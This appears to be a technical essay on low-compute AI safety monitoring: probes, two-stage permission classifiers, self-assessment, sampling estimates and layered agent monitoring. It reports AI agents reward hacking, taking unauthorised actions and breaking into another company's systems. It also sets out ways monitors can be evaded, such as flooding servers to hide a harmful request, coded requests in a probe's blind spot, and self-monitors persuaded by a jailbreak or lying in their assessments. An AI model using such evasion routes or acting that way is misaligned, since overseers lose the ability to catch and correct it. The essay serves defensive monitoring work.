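The gain in detection was also small. Compared with a linear probe, the full polynomial raised F1 by 0.8 points on Gemma 3, 1.4 on gpt-oss-20b, 1.2 on a small Llama model and less than 0.1 on Qwen3-30B. It did slightly better than small neural networks of similar size on all four models. Accuracy improved more for some categories of harm, by up to 10%, but adding terms did not always help. F1 fell by about 9 to 13 points between the validation and test data for every type of probe, so the shift between datasets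 mattered far more than the choice of classifier.

Like other uncertainty rules, this design can't correct the linear probe when it confidently misclassifies a prompt, because the check stops there. The later terms use the same averaged activations as the probe, so they are also unlikely to detect a short harmful passage whose signal is diluted by averaging over a long prompt.

### Goodfire's monitors

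Companies also sell monitors that need little compute. Goodfire, which develops tools for studying the internals of AI models, trained probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by cheating. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) reports that the probes caught cases that language models missed when reading the monitored model's written reasoning, and that the probes worked well on data outside their training data.

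In October 2026, Goodfire claimed 93% detection at about a thousandth of the cost. The company sells the method, so it has an interest in favourable comparisons, and a detection rate is hard to compare with other results without the matching false-positive rate.

Screening with a small probe also saves less compute when bad cases are common. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs when it tested three open models on three sets of agent tasks. At those rates, even a perfect probe that passed every flagged run to a larger monitor would avoid only 4 to 50% of the monitor's checks. An operator would then do better to accept the probe's confident flags and send only the doubtful ones to the monitor.

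### When the second check makes detection worse

In Claude Code's auto mode, the second check cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also increased misses. The miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17% on Anthropic's 52 real cases, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data elsewhere.

The second stage could not reduce misses, because it never checks the actions that the first stage allowed. Its delegation value for dangerous actions is therefore zero at best.

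The exchange may still be worthwhile. Out of 100,000 harmless actions, the second stage releases about 8,100 that the first stage would have blocked. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, the second stage would also release about one more dangerous action. An operator who considers that worse than 8,100 unnecessary interruptions should use the first stage alone.

The two stages' inputs differ only in the final instruction, so the server can reuse most of the cached work from the first stage. Most of the second stage's added computation goes to generating its reasoning, but it gets no new information. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

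Two other escalation rules in auto mode don't depend on a score. File reads and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, which saves compute where mistakes are usually easy to reverse. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user to decide. Users may miss dangerous actions, though. In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands inserted into their sessions, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

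In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of auto mode on vaguely worded requests, such as requests to delete old files without specifying whose. Auto mode approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond what the benchmark permitted, and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones. The sample is small, and in two repeat tests on the same 24 actions, auto mode approved 10 and 16 of them.

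A stronger model did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because Opus refused all 197 second-stage requests and the software treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134. In two competing products, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, stronger models missed slightly more than the standard ones.

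Most of these errors could not be reliably identified from the available information. Across the three products, 132 of 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the output of the agent's tools. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could change, such as only one person's files. On the same actions, Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8%, and its wrongful blocks fell from 42% to 2%.

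## Claude's assessment of its own conversations

If the model that held a conversation also checks it, the monitor does not have to reread the conversation. Anthropic has used this method, which it calls self-assessment, on Claude since June 2026. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) explains that the system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies to assess the conversation's safety. Claude then writes a short assessment that states the type of harm, if any, the priority for human review, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence reason.

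Users don't see the assessment, and it does not become part of the later conversation, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method. The report says that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, applied Anthropic's full safety rules to example conversations, and Claude learned to reproduce the stronger model's assessments. Claude trained only on the text of the assessments, so it did not learn to imitate the harmful conversations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded assessments with the correct format, labels and refusal status, and with a priority close to the one the stronger model gave.

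Because Claude learned the rules in training, the instruction can be short. But a large change to the rules probably requires more training, whereas the operator of a prompted monitor can edit the prompt.

### Reusing the KV cache

When Claude finishes a reply, the server still has the conversation's KV cache in memory, so Claude only has to process the instruction to assess the conversation and the few tokens of the assessment.

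Suppose the conversation has 10,000 tokens, the instruction 40 and the assessment 10. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token, so self-assessment takes 50 × 2N = 100N operations. A separate model of the same size would have to process all 10,050 tokens, which takes 20,100N operations, or 201 times as many.

This count leaves out attention, in which a model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Comparing the 50 new tokens with the cached ones takes about 500,000 comparisons, while processing everything from the beginning takes about 50 million. *Activated LoRA* (2025) gives the general rule that this work grows with the number of cached tokens times the number of new ones if there is a cache, and with the square of the total otherwise.

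A smaller guard model would narrow the gap, but in this example it would use less compute than self-assessment only if it had less than 0.5% of Claude's parameters. If Claude used 200 billion parameters per token (Anthropic does not publish the number), the guard could have at most about 1 billion, the size of Llama Guard 3-1B.

The saving is smaller when a conversation has many turns. If the 10,000 tokens come in 20 turns of 500, self-assessment runs 20 times and processes 1,000 extra tokens in total. A separate guard that reread the whole conversation after every reply would process 106,000. A guard that kept its own cache between turns would process only 11,000, but the operator would need memory for a second cache of every open conversation.

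凤凰网 reports that self-assessment adds less than 2% to the compute for Claude's production traffic, with about ten output tokens per assessment. Ten tokens is too few for a full sentence, so Claude might write the explanation only when it flags something. With the token counts assumed above, the overhead would be 10% for turns of 500 tokens and fall below 2% only for turns of more than 2,500. Turns that long are common when a coding agent reads files, but not in short chats.

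Claude's check of a conversation has to run soon after the reply, because a server that has deleted the cache must process the whole conversation again. The check also keeps the cache in memory slightly longer, since writing ten tokens at 80 tokens per second takes an eighth of a second.

Developers who do not want to retrain the main model can put the monitor in an adapter, a small set of extra weights. An ordinary adapter changes the intermediate results that the cache stores, so it can't use the main model's cache, and vLLM keeps their caches separate by default. An Activated LoRA adapter doesn't change the results for text that comes before the adapter is switched on. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) describes a version of vLLM in which these adapters and the main model use each other's caches.

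Sharing a cache does not seem to reduce accuracy by itself. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) presents an adapter that scores every token as a small model generates its answer. The adapter's F1 on answers was 81.4 with a shared cache and 81.2 with a separate one. The recommended version caught 83.6% of unsafe answers at a false-positive rate of 5%, compared with 84.7% for a separate guard of the same size and 71.8% for a probe. It added 3.5% to the time per token and needed 9 MB of extra memory, while the guard added 86% and needed about 2 GB.

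However, the adapter needed about 41% more arithmetic than the model alone. The delay was short because a device that serves one user spends most of its time reading weights from memory, which leaves its arithmetic units idle. A busy server uses that spare capacity for other users' requests, so the same adapter could slow it down much more. Zibakhsh and colleagues measured accuracy only on a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

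### Agreement with a stronger classifier

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger model, prompted as a classifier, had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those that the classifier had rated high priority. The false-positive rate was 1%.

These figures measure agreement with another monitor, so the true recall could be higher or lower. Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful, and the classifier flags 900 of them along with 100 harmless ones. Self-assessment flags 780 of the 1,000 that the classifier flagged. If these include all 100 harmless ones, it may have caught only 680 harmful conversations. If they include none, it has caught 780 and may also have caught the 100 that the classifier missed. Its true recall could therefore be anywhere from 68% to 88%.

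The false-positive rate has the same problem, because a conversation that Claude correctly flags counts as a false alarm if the classifier missed it. Claude learned the task from a stronger model's assessments, so if the classifier makes the same mistakes as that model, Claude's copies of them count as correct.

According to 凤凰网, Anthropic also compared models of four sizes at a false-positive rate of 1%. Recall rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. The 96% is well above the 78% for Fable 5, so the two figures probably come from different test data. The increase with size suggests that self-assessment is a poor choice for a small chatbot. Its developer would do better with a separate guard, which can be more capable than the chatbot.

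In another test, Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. Recall on the missing type of harm hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. This is useful for a monitor that has to detect new kinds of misuse. But Claude had certainly read about fraud and hacking in its general training, so the test shows that it can apply existing knowledge to a new task, and a form of misuse that nobody had yet written about would be a harder test.

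### Grouping flags by account

Anthropic runs self-assessment asynchronously, so users receive their answers regardless of the result. It also tried using the method to block answers, but most of the attacks that worked without it still worked. According to 凤凰网, blocking shows attackers which requests trigger the monitor, so they can keep rewording them until one gets through. With an asynchronous monitor, attackers do not learn that Claude has flagged them.

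A false-positive rate of 1% would be too high if people had to read every flag. Anthropic instead groups each day's flags by organisation and sends its safety team the accounts with several high-risk flags.

An invented example shows why grouping helps. Suppose a million harmless accounts each have 20 conversations a day, and a reviewer checks any account that gets three or more flags that day. Reviewing every flagged conversation separately would mean checking 200,000 false flags a day. If the errors are independent, only about one harmless account in 1,000 would reach three flags, so reviewers would check about 1,000 of them. An account with 20 harmful conversations would almost certainly reach three flags at a recall of 78%, and would do so about 64% of the time even at 16%, the recall of the smallest model in Anthropic's comparison.

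Large customers need a different rule, because 100,000 harmless conversations would produce about 1,000 false flags by chance. Errors also cluster in practice. For example, a company that tests software for security flaws may send requests all day that look like attacks. An administrator can list the company's permitted targets in the assessment instruction. Claude then accepts work on those targets and still flags attacks on others.

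Grouping works best for large-scale misuse. In one investigation, Anthropic used self-assessment to find more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer, and gave the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. Zhang and colleagues write that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. In February, the company was still giving asynchronous monitoring a low priority.

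Someone who needs only one dangerous answer is much harder to catch this way. The answer arrives before anyone reviews the flag, and a single flag may not bring the account to a reviewer's attention. Anthropic's blocking classifiers are better suited to that threat, at least for the weapons they cover.

### A monitor that depends on the model it judges

The main objection to self-assessment is that the monitor has the same weights and context as the model it is checking. *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) calls this a "circular dependency". If a jailbreak has persuaded Claude to help with something harmful, the same text is still in context when Claude assesses the conversation, and may persuade it that nothing is wrong. A separate guard also reads the jailbreak, but may be less likely to be fooled because the attacker wrote it to work on Claude.

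In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the same action presented either as something the user had supplied in a new conversation or as the model's own earlier output. Models often rated actions as safer or more correct when they were presented as the model's own.

The clearest results come from code, because the researchers could test whether it worked. When models rated their own code in a new conversation, their ratings separated working from broken code with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the code was in the model's previous turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in the same reply. In another test, models were up to five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious hidden instruction. Letting models reason for longer did not consistently help.

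A developer could easily overlook this bias because the AUROC was 0.99 in every format when the code came from a different model. A test on a fixed collection of other models' outputs would therefore make a self-monitor look better than it is in use. Khullar and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, warn that sharing a KV cache to save money probably weakens detection. Moving the transcript to a new conversation avoids the bias but requires processing the transcript again, which takes about 200 times the compute in the 10,000-token example.

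These results may not apply fully to Claude's self-assessment. The models in the study rated their own actions, while self-assessment mostly concerns what the user asked for. Anthropic also trained Claude for the task, whereas the study used only prompts, simple datasets and older models. The bias is more likely to matter when Claude reports its own behaviour, such as unauthorised actions it took as an agent. Self-assessment has caught some of these, according to 凤凰网, but that doesn't show how many it missed.

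Using a separate model would not make the monitor fully independent either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims and found that choosing models from different families made their errors less correlated but did not remove their shared blind spot. Reading the models' activations with probes did not make the errors more independent, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.25 for written answers.

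Even partly independent monitors can be useful together. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful conversations. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same conversation 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.25, the figure is

0.1² + 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0325

or about 3%. This is three times as many misses as with independent errors, but still only a third as many as with one monitor.

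Anthropic answers the objection similarly, since Zhang and colleagues describe self-assessment as an additional layer among several defences. O'Shei also expects companies to keep such checks and pair them with fixed controls that a model can't get around by persuasion. Self-assessment then only has to catch some of what the other layers miss. At less than 2% extra compute, it can be worthwhile even if its errors overlap with theirs.

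The argument is weaker if the threat is Claude itself. A model that had learned to deceive people in its replies could also lie in its assessments, a limitation 凤凰网 mentions in its account of the method. A clean self-assessment would then be little evidence that the model had behaved well, and the operator would need a different monitor.

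## Monitoring only a sample of the traffic

An operator who does not want to rely on Claude's own assessments can run a separate, stronger model on part of the traffic. Strong checks can take a lot of compute; safety reasoning took up to 16% of the total in some recent launches, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt oss safeguard*. Running the same checks on a random 1% of cases would reduce that to about 0.2%. The monitor would be just as accurate on the cases it checks, but it would not check the other 99%.

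### One bad event or many

If the operator checks a random share p of exchanges with a monitor whose recall is r, the probability of catching any given bad exchange is p·r. At p = 1% and r = 80%, that is 0.8%.

False flags fall in the same proportion, so precision doesn't change. In the service with 10 million exchanges a day, a 1% sample would produce about 100 false flags instead of 10,000, and reviewing them would take a little over three hours instead of 336. It would also produce slightly less than one true flag a day on average.

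Sampling works much better against a campaign, in which someone does the same harmful thing many times. The chance that the sample contains at least one of n bad events is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each event is sampled independently with probability p = 1%, the chance of sampling at least one is 40% for 50 events and 95% for 300. At p = 5%, 59 events are enough to reach 95%.

The monitor also has to recognise the event when it sees one. Including its recall gives

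1 − (1 − p·r)ⁿ

With r = 80% and p = 1%, the chance of detection falls to 33% for 50 events and 91% for 300, and a 95% chance requires 373 events instead of 299.

This version of the formula assumes that the monitor's misses are independent, which is unlikely when one person sends variations of the same request. A monitor might have a recall of 80% because it catches every attack of four common kinds and none of a fifth. If a campaign uses only one of the five kinds, and each is equally likely, the chance of catching it within 300 events is 0.8 × 95%, or 76%, and cannot exceed 80% however long the campaign lasts.

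The result also depends on whether the operator samples accounts or conversations. If the system picks 1% of accounts and monitors all their traffic, it has a 1% chance of including a campaign run from a single account, whether that account sends 50 harmful requests or 5,000. Sampling individual conversations gives a much better chance of including some part of the campaign, but the monitor checks each conversation on its own and may miss a harmful goal that someone has split into innocent-looking pieces.

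Sampling can't replace a blocking monitor. If the monitor checks a random 1% of requests and detects 80% of the harmful ones it checks, a harmful request gets through 99.2% of the time. The first detection comes on average at the 125th attempt, after the attacker has received 124 answers. That may be acceptable for spam, where the operator can close the account and limit the total damage, but not when a single answer is dangerous.

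### Estimating how much gets through

A random sample can also help measure how many bad cases another monitor misses. Suppose a lightweight monitor checks every exchange, and a stronger one rechecks a random 3,000 of those the first one passed. If the stronger monitor finds nothing wrong, the true rate of misses is probably low, but not necessarily zero.

If a share q of the passed exchanges is bad, the chance of finding none in n random checks is (1 − q)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−nq). This falls to 5% when nq is about 3. With 95% confidence, therefore,

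q ≤ 3/n

If a strong monitor checks a random sample of n exchanges and finds no bad ones, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of bad exchanges at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 3,000 checks the limit is 0.1%, so there could still be 10,000 bad exchanges among 10 million. If the monitor catches only 80% of the bad exchanges it reads, the limit rises to 0.125%, or 12,500 exchanges.

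The limit depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the share of traffic they cover. A sample of 3,000 exchanges gives a limit of 0.1% whether the service handles 100,000 exchanges a day or 10 million, but that 0.1% is 100 exchanges a day in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

The 0.1% is a share of all passed exchanges, not of the bad ones, so it is weak evidence of recall. If the service has only 100 bad exchanges a day, a lightweight monitor that missed all of them would easily pass this test. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 90%, the operator needs 29 known bad cases, and the lightweight monitor has to catch them all. At a rate of 100 bad exchanges in 10 million, finding 29 by random sampling would take about 2.9 million strong checks.

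If the sample contains k bad cases, the typical error in the estimated rate is about 1/√k of the estimate, so an operator needs to find around 100 bad cases to measure the rate to within 10%. Someone also has to review the monitor's flags before counting them, because false flags would inflate the estimate. A strong monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about three exchanges in a sample of 3,000.

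### Sampling some groups more heavily

Uniform sampling gives every exchange the same chance of selection. It is simple and needs no information about the exchanges. An attacker also can't find a kind of request that the sample avoids, provided the selection is random and not, for example, every hundredth request.

Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups and samples each one separately. Suppose a service handles 950,000 chats and 50,000 agent sessions, and can run only 2,000 strong checks. A uniform sample would contain about 100 agent sessions, so even if all of them were harmless, the upper limit on the rate of harmful sessions would be 3% by the rule of three. Checking 1,000 from each group would lower that limit to 0.3%. The limit for chats would rise from 0.16% to 0.3%, because the sample would include fewer of them.

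The operator then has to correct for the unequal rates. Each checked agent session represents 50 sessions, and each checked chat represents 950 chats. If the monitor finds ten bad sessions and one bad chat, the estimated total is

10 × 50 + 1 × 950 = 1,450

Ignoring the groups and multiplying the overall rate of 11 in 2,000 by a million would give 5,500, nearly four times as many.

The groups can also be based on a signal that something went wrong. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used reasoning models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened and to judge whether ChatGPT had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT wrote code that removed entire rows without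 checking what the user meant. Nobody could have been sure this was a mistake until the user complained.

A signal of this strength is useful for finding problems but misses most of them. Suppose the user's mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and the violation rate is 2% in those and 1% in the rest. Reviewing only the 10% finds twice as many violations per check as reviewing the rest would. But 82% of all violations are in the other conversations, where the user didn't seem to mind or didn't notice.

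The best way to divide the checks depends on their purpose. To catch as many violations as possible, an operator should check only the group with the higher violation rate. If the goal is the most precise estimate of total violations, the operator should sample each group at a rate proportional to its standard deviation, √(q(1 − q)), where q is the group's violation rate. With violation rates of 2% and 1%, the worse group would be sampled only about 1.4 times as heavily as the other.

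### Weighting by a score

Score-weighted sampling gives every exchange i its own probability of selection, π_i, which is higher when a cheap monitor finds the exchange more suspicious. To estimate the total number of bad exchanges, the operator gives each one found a weight of 1/π_i and adds up the weights:

T = Σ 1/π_i, over the bad exchanges in the sample

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Each bad exchange has probability π_i of being sampled, and it adds 1/π_i to the total if it is sampled and nothing otherwise. It adds 1 on average, so the average of T over many samples is the true number of bad exchanges. This holds even if the lightweight monitor's scores are inaccurate, as long as every bad exchange has a nonzero chance of selection. The system has to record π_i at selection, because nobody can reconstruct the weights later if the lightweight monitor has changed.

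*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies a related method, importance sampling, to a model's possible answers to one prompt. Harmful answers may be so rare that ordinary sampling would almost never produce one. Importance sampling draws answers from a different distribution, in which harmful ones are more common, and weights them to correct for the difference.

#### When the score works

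Suppose a service has logged a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and can run at most 10,000 strong checks. Suppose its low-compute score comes from the classifier in *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026), which was designed to review logged conversations. The paper reports that this classifier catches 78.6% of harmful requests when it may flag at most 5% of safe items. It uses 3.2 billion parameters per token and scores a text in one pass, without generating any text.

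The classifier would flag 50,736 of the million requests, including 786 of the 1,000 harmful ones. The other 214 would be among the 949,264 requests it didn't flag. The table shows how many harmful requests the strong monitor would find on average in different samples, assuming it makes no mistakes. The last column is the standard error of the estimated number of harmful requests in all the traffic.

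| Checks on flagged requests | Checks on the rest | Harmful requests found | Standard error of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 507 (uniform sample) | About 9,493 | 10 | 315 |
| 3,000 | 7,000 | 48 | 203 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 79 | 218 |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 124 | 325 |

Using 8,000 checks on flagged requests and 2,000 on the rest finds 12 times as many harmful requests as a uniform sample, but the estimate of their total is slightly less precise. Each harmful request found in the flagged group counts as about 6 in the estimate, while each one found among the rest counts as about 475. In most samples, the 2,000 checks on the rest find nothing, and the estimate is about 786. When they find one harmful request, it rises to about 1,261. The estimate is correct on average over many samples, but a single day's figure could mislead the operator.

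The 3,000 and 7,000 split is close to the best possible for estimation, but it finds fewer than half as many harmful requests as the 8,000 and 2,000 split. An even split is a reasonable compromise between the two purposes here. It finds 79 harmful requests and has a much smaller standard error than a uniform sample.

Some monitors produce scores that are poorly suited to ranking requests. Ovalle and colleagues found that prompted reasoning models give probabilities that cluster near 0 or 1, and that these models did much worse under the 5% limit. Such scores can separate requests into two groups but can't rank the many requests within each.

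#### When the score has a blind spot

Now suppose attackers have found a coded way to ask for something dangerous, and they use it in another 500 of the million requests. The lightweight classifier doesn't detect the code and gives all 500 a low score.

A uniform sample of 10,000 requests would contain about five of the coded requests, with a 99.3% chance of including at least one. A sample with 8,000 checks on flagged requests and 2,000 on the rest would contain about one, with a 35% chance of missing them all. If the operator spent all 10,000 checks on flagged requests, it would find about 155 ordinary harmful requests and none of the coded ones. Neither repeating this every day for a year nor reweighting the results would help, because the coded requests could never be selected. The estimated total of harmful requests would stay near 786 when the true number was 1,500.

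The 155 successes could make this problem hard to notice, because the strong monitor's results would keep showing that the classifier's flags were useful. To guard against this, an operator can reserve some checks for a uniform sample. In this example, 2,000 uniform checks a day would include about one coded request, so a campaign lasting a week would almost certainly appear in the sample. The other 8,000 checks could still go to the flagged requests.

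### LASER

The low-compute score can also improve as the strong monitor runs. OpenAI describes LASER, short for Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively, on its *Alignment Research Blog*. LASER combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find data worth using in safety evaluations. A logistic classifier works like a linear probe, but takes embeddings as input instead of activations. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and similar texts have similar embeddings.

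In a recursive method of this kind, the reasoning model labels some conversations, and the classifier learns from the labels and scores the whole collection. The reasoning model then labels conversations that the classifier has picked out, adding training examples for the next round. The system needs to compute each embedding only once. With 1,000 numbers per embedding, rescoring a million conversations takes a billion multiplications, fewer than a small guard model needs for a single token.

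An invented example shows how much such a loop could help. Suppose a million conversations include 1,000 bad ones, and the reasoning model reads 10,000 per round. In the first round, it reads a random sample and finds about ten bad ones. A classifier trained on so few examples will be poor, but suppose its 10,000 highest-scoring conversations include a fifth of the remaining bad ones. The reasoning model reads these in the second round and finds 198. If the retrained classifier's next selection includes half of the rest, the third round finds 396. After reading 30,000 conversations, the reasoning model has found about 600 bad ones, compared with 30 in a random sample of the same size.

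The loop can also miss a category of bad conversations if the first round contains no example of it. If ten of the million conversations show some unusual failure, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one. Later rounds will find the failure only if its embeddings resemble those of failures in the classifier's training data, or if each round includes some random conversations. The resulting collection is useful for testing a model, but it can't be used to estimate how common each failure is without selection probabilities.

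Software engineers have used a similar loop to find bugs. The method in *Adaptive Bug Isolation* (2010) starts by monitoring a small part of a program after release, then moves the monitoring towards the parts that seem to predict failures. The method is selective because most software is mostly correct, so nearly everything a monitor could record predicts failure poorly.

### Switching a monitor on and off

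All the sampling methods so far fix the number of checks, or the chance of each one, in advance. A program whose activity comes in bursts can still exceed its time budget, because a fixed share of a burst may be more than the machine can handle. In *Software Monitoring with Controllable Overhead*, Huang, Seyster and colleagues (2012) fixed the budget instead and let the amount of monitoring vary.

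Overhead here is the time spent monitoring divided by the time the program would take without monitoring. With a target of 10%, a program that normally runs for 100 seconds may take 110. A controller keeps measuring the overhead, turns monitoring off when the overhead gets too close to the target, and turns monitoring on again as soon as there is time to spare.

One monitor recorded the smallest and largest value of every integer variable in a program. Recording every change in a file-compression program would have increased its running time by about 120%. When the monitor skipped some changes to meet a target increase of 10%, the ranges it recorded were typically at least 90% as wide as the true ones. Skipping changes does little harm here because successive values of a variable tend to be close together, as when a program counts upwards. Successive requests from a language model's users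 have no such continuity, so a harmful request may come between two harmless ones and be skipped.

The controller itself also slows the program, by 4% even with a target overhead of 0%, because the instructions that decide whether to monitor remain in the code. An earlier version read the processor's clock at every measurement, which slowed the program by 23% even with all monitoring turned off. Huang and colleagues fixed this by having a separate thread store the time for the monitor to read. But when the thread updated the time only ten times a second, most checks seemed to take no time, and the overhead exceeded the target.

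The simplest controller turned off all monitoring whenever the program exceeded its budget, so the monitor could miss changes made during busy periods. In the compression program, some variables changed once or twice and one changed 2.5 billion times. Three variables changed between 10 and 100 times, during periods of heavy activity when the controller had often turned monitoring off. The monitor recorded at most one change for each of them, so its accuracy on all three was zero.

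A more elaborate controller gave each part of the program its own share of the budget, much as stratified sampling gives each group its own share of the sample. It was more accurate on variables with fewer than 100 changes and less accurate on those with more than a million, partly because running it left less time for monitoring. Average accuracy across all variables was about the same. For safety monitoring, the more elaborate controller would usually be the better choice, because rare events are often the important ones.

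Gaps in monitoring that depend on activity are also easier to exploit than random gaps. If an AI company's monitor skipped checks whenever its servers were busy, an attacker could send a flood of harmless requests and hide a harmful one among them.

Another of their monitors looked for blocks of memory that a program had reserved but not used for a long time. Gaps in this monitoring cause false alarms instead of misses, because a block looks unused if the program used it while the monitor was off. Huang and colleagues avoided this by controlling the monitoring of each block separately and pausing it only just after the program had used that block. A short pause then loses nothing, because the monitor has just recorded that the block is in use. With a target overhead of 0%, the monitor's actual overhead was only 1.1%.

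### Estimating what happened in the gaps

Kalajdzic et al. (2013) explain that gaps in what a monitor observes make its results uncertain, which led this line of research to estimate the program's state. Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues (2011) introduced the method in *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*. They tested it on a software model of a Mars rover, using the requirement that every command eventually succeed without failing first.

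The method uses a hidden Markov model, which describes a system as moving between unseen states with fixed probabilities. Each state also has a probability of producing each kind of event that a monitor can record. In the example, after the rover sends a command to an instrument, the system has a 93% probability of moving to a state that reports the outcome. In that state, the report is a success 97% of the time and a failure 3% of the time.

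Suppose the monitor records a command and its dispatch to the instrument, then misses exactly one event. The chance that the missing event was a success is

0.93 × 0.97 = 0.90

The hidden Markov model gives a 90% probability that the command succeeded, whereas a monitor that ignored the gap would report that it never did.

For longer gaps, the algorithm steps through the missing events one at a time, each time updating the probability of every combination of the system's state and the monitor's state. If the number of missing events is unknown, it averages over the possible numbers. If the locations of the gaps are unknown, it allows for a possible gap after every recorded event. In the rover tests, which simulated the gaps, Stoller and colleagues found that the estimated probabilities were highly accurate, and much better than the results of checking the incomplete record as if nothing were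 missing.

A developer can train the hidden Markov model automatically, but this requires complete recordings, which means monitoring every event for a while. The estimates also assume that the system behaves during the gaps as it did in those recordings. That assumption is reasonable for a rover carrying out routine commands, but much less so for a person trying to avoid the monitor.

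## OpenAI's layered monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a cascade of four automated layers that monitors the AI agents the company trains, tests and uses internally. People respond after the automated layers have run. The system looks mainly for unauthorised actions by agents rather than harmful requests from users. The checks run asynchronously, so an agent keeps working in the meantime.

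### What each layer reads

The first layer is a set of probes that read the agent's activations. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), they run at every token the model generates. Probes need so little compute that they can check all monitored traffic.

When a probe flags a possible problem, a separate language model reviews the transcript, including the agent's actions and written reasoning. The reviewer has to process the text from the beginning, so if it is as large as the agent's model, the review can take about as much compute as the session itself.

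If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent takes over. It can decide what to look up next, and each step requires another model call on a growing record. The last automated layer is a wider investigation, which may have to cover many sessions if several agents acted together. These later checks look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

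After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the breach. It had about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million file fragments from the agents' message board. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse this material, or about $300 per transcript. At that price, full investigations of 10,000 sessions a day would cost $3 million a day.

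Human review is even slower. A million-token transcript contains about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Staff can read only selected passages, so they depend on the automated layers to find the right ones.

The table shows how the compute used for monitoring could add up. All the numbers are invented, and a value of 1 is the compute that the agent itself used for one session.

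| Layer | Share of sessions it handles | Cost per session handled | Average cost over all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 100% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Reviewer | 8% | 1 | 0.08 |
| Investigating agent | 0.5% | 10 | 0.05 |
| Wider investigation | 0.05% | 100 | 0.05 |

The total overhead is 18%. The wider investigation handles only one session in 2,000 but uses more than a quarter of the monitoring compute. Each false alarm from the reviewer that reaches the investigating agent uses as much compute as ten reviews.

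### The random 5%

OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the cases that the probes did not flag. Each confirmed problem in this sample represents about 20 in the unflagged traffic, so the company can estimate how many bad cases the probes miss.

Suppose the probes flag 30,000 of a million sessions, and the reviewer finds 800 real problems among them. It also checks 48,500 of the unflagged sessions, or 5%, and finds 10 more. The probes therefore missed an estimated 10 × 20 = 200 problems, so their recall is about 800/1,000, or 80%. Because the estimate of missed problems is based on only ten cases, the recall could plausibly be from 69% to 89%.

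The estimate also assumes that the reviewer recognises problems equally well in flagged and unflagged sessions. Cases that the probes miss may be harder for the reviewer too. If the reviewer recognises 80% of the problems in flagged sessions but half of those in unflagged ones, the probes actually caught 1,000 problems and missed 400, so their recall is 71%. The estimate would omit any kind of misbehaviour that neither the probes nor the reviewer recognises.

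A sample this small is unlikely to catch a single event. It is more useful during training, when a model attempts similar tasks many times and a bad behavior may recur in hundreds of attempts. Developers can also train better probes on the misses they find.

The random check uses a noticeable amount of compute. In the invented example, it accounts for about 0.05 of the total compute of 0.18, roughly as much as all the investigating agent's work.

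### How large the reviewer needs to be

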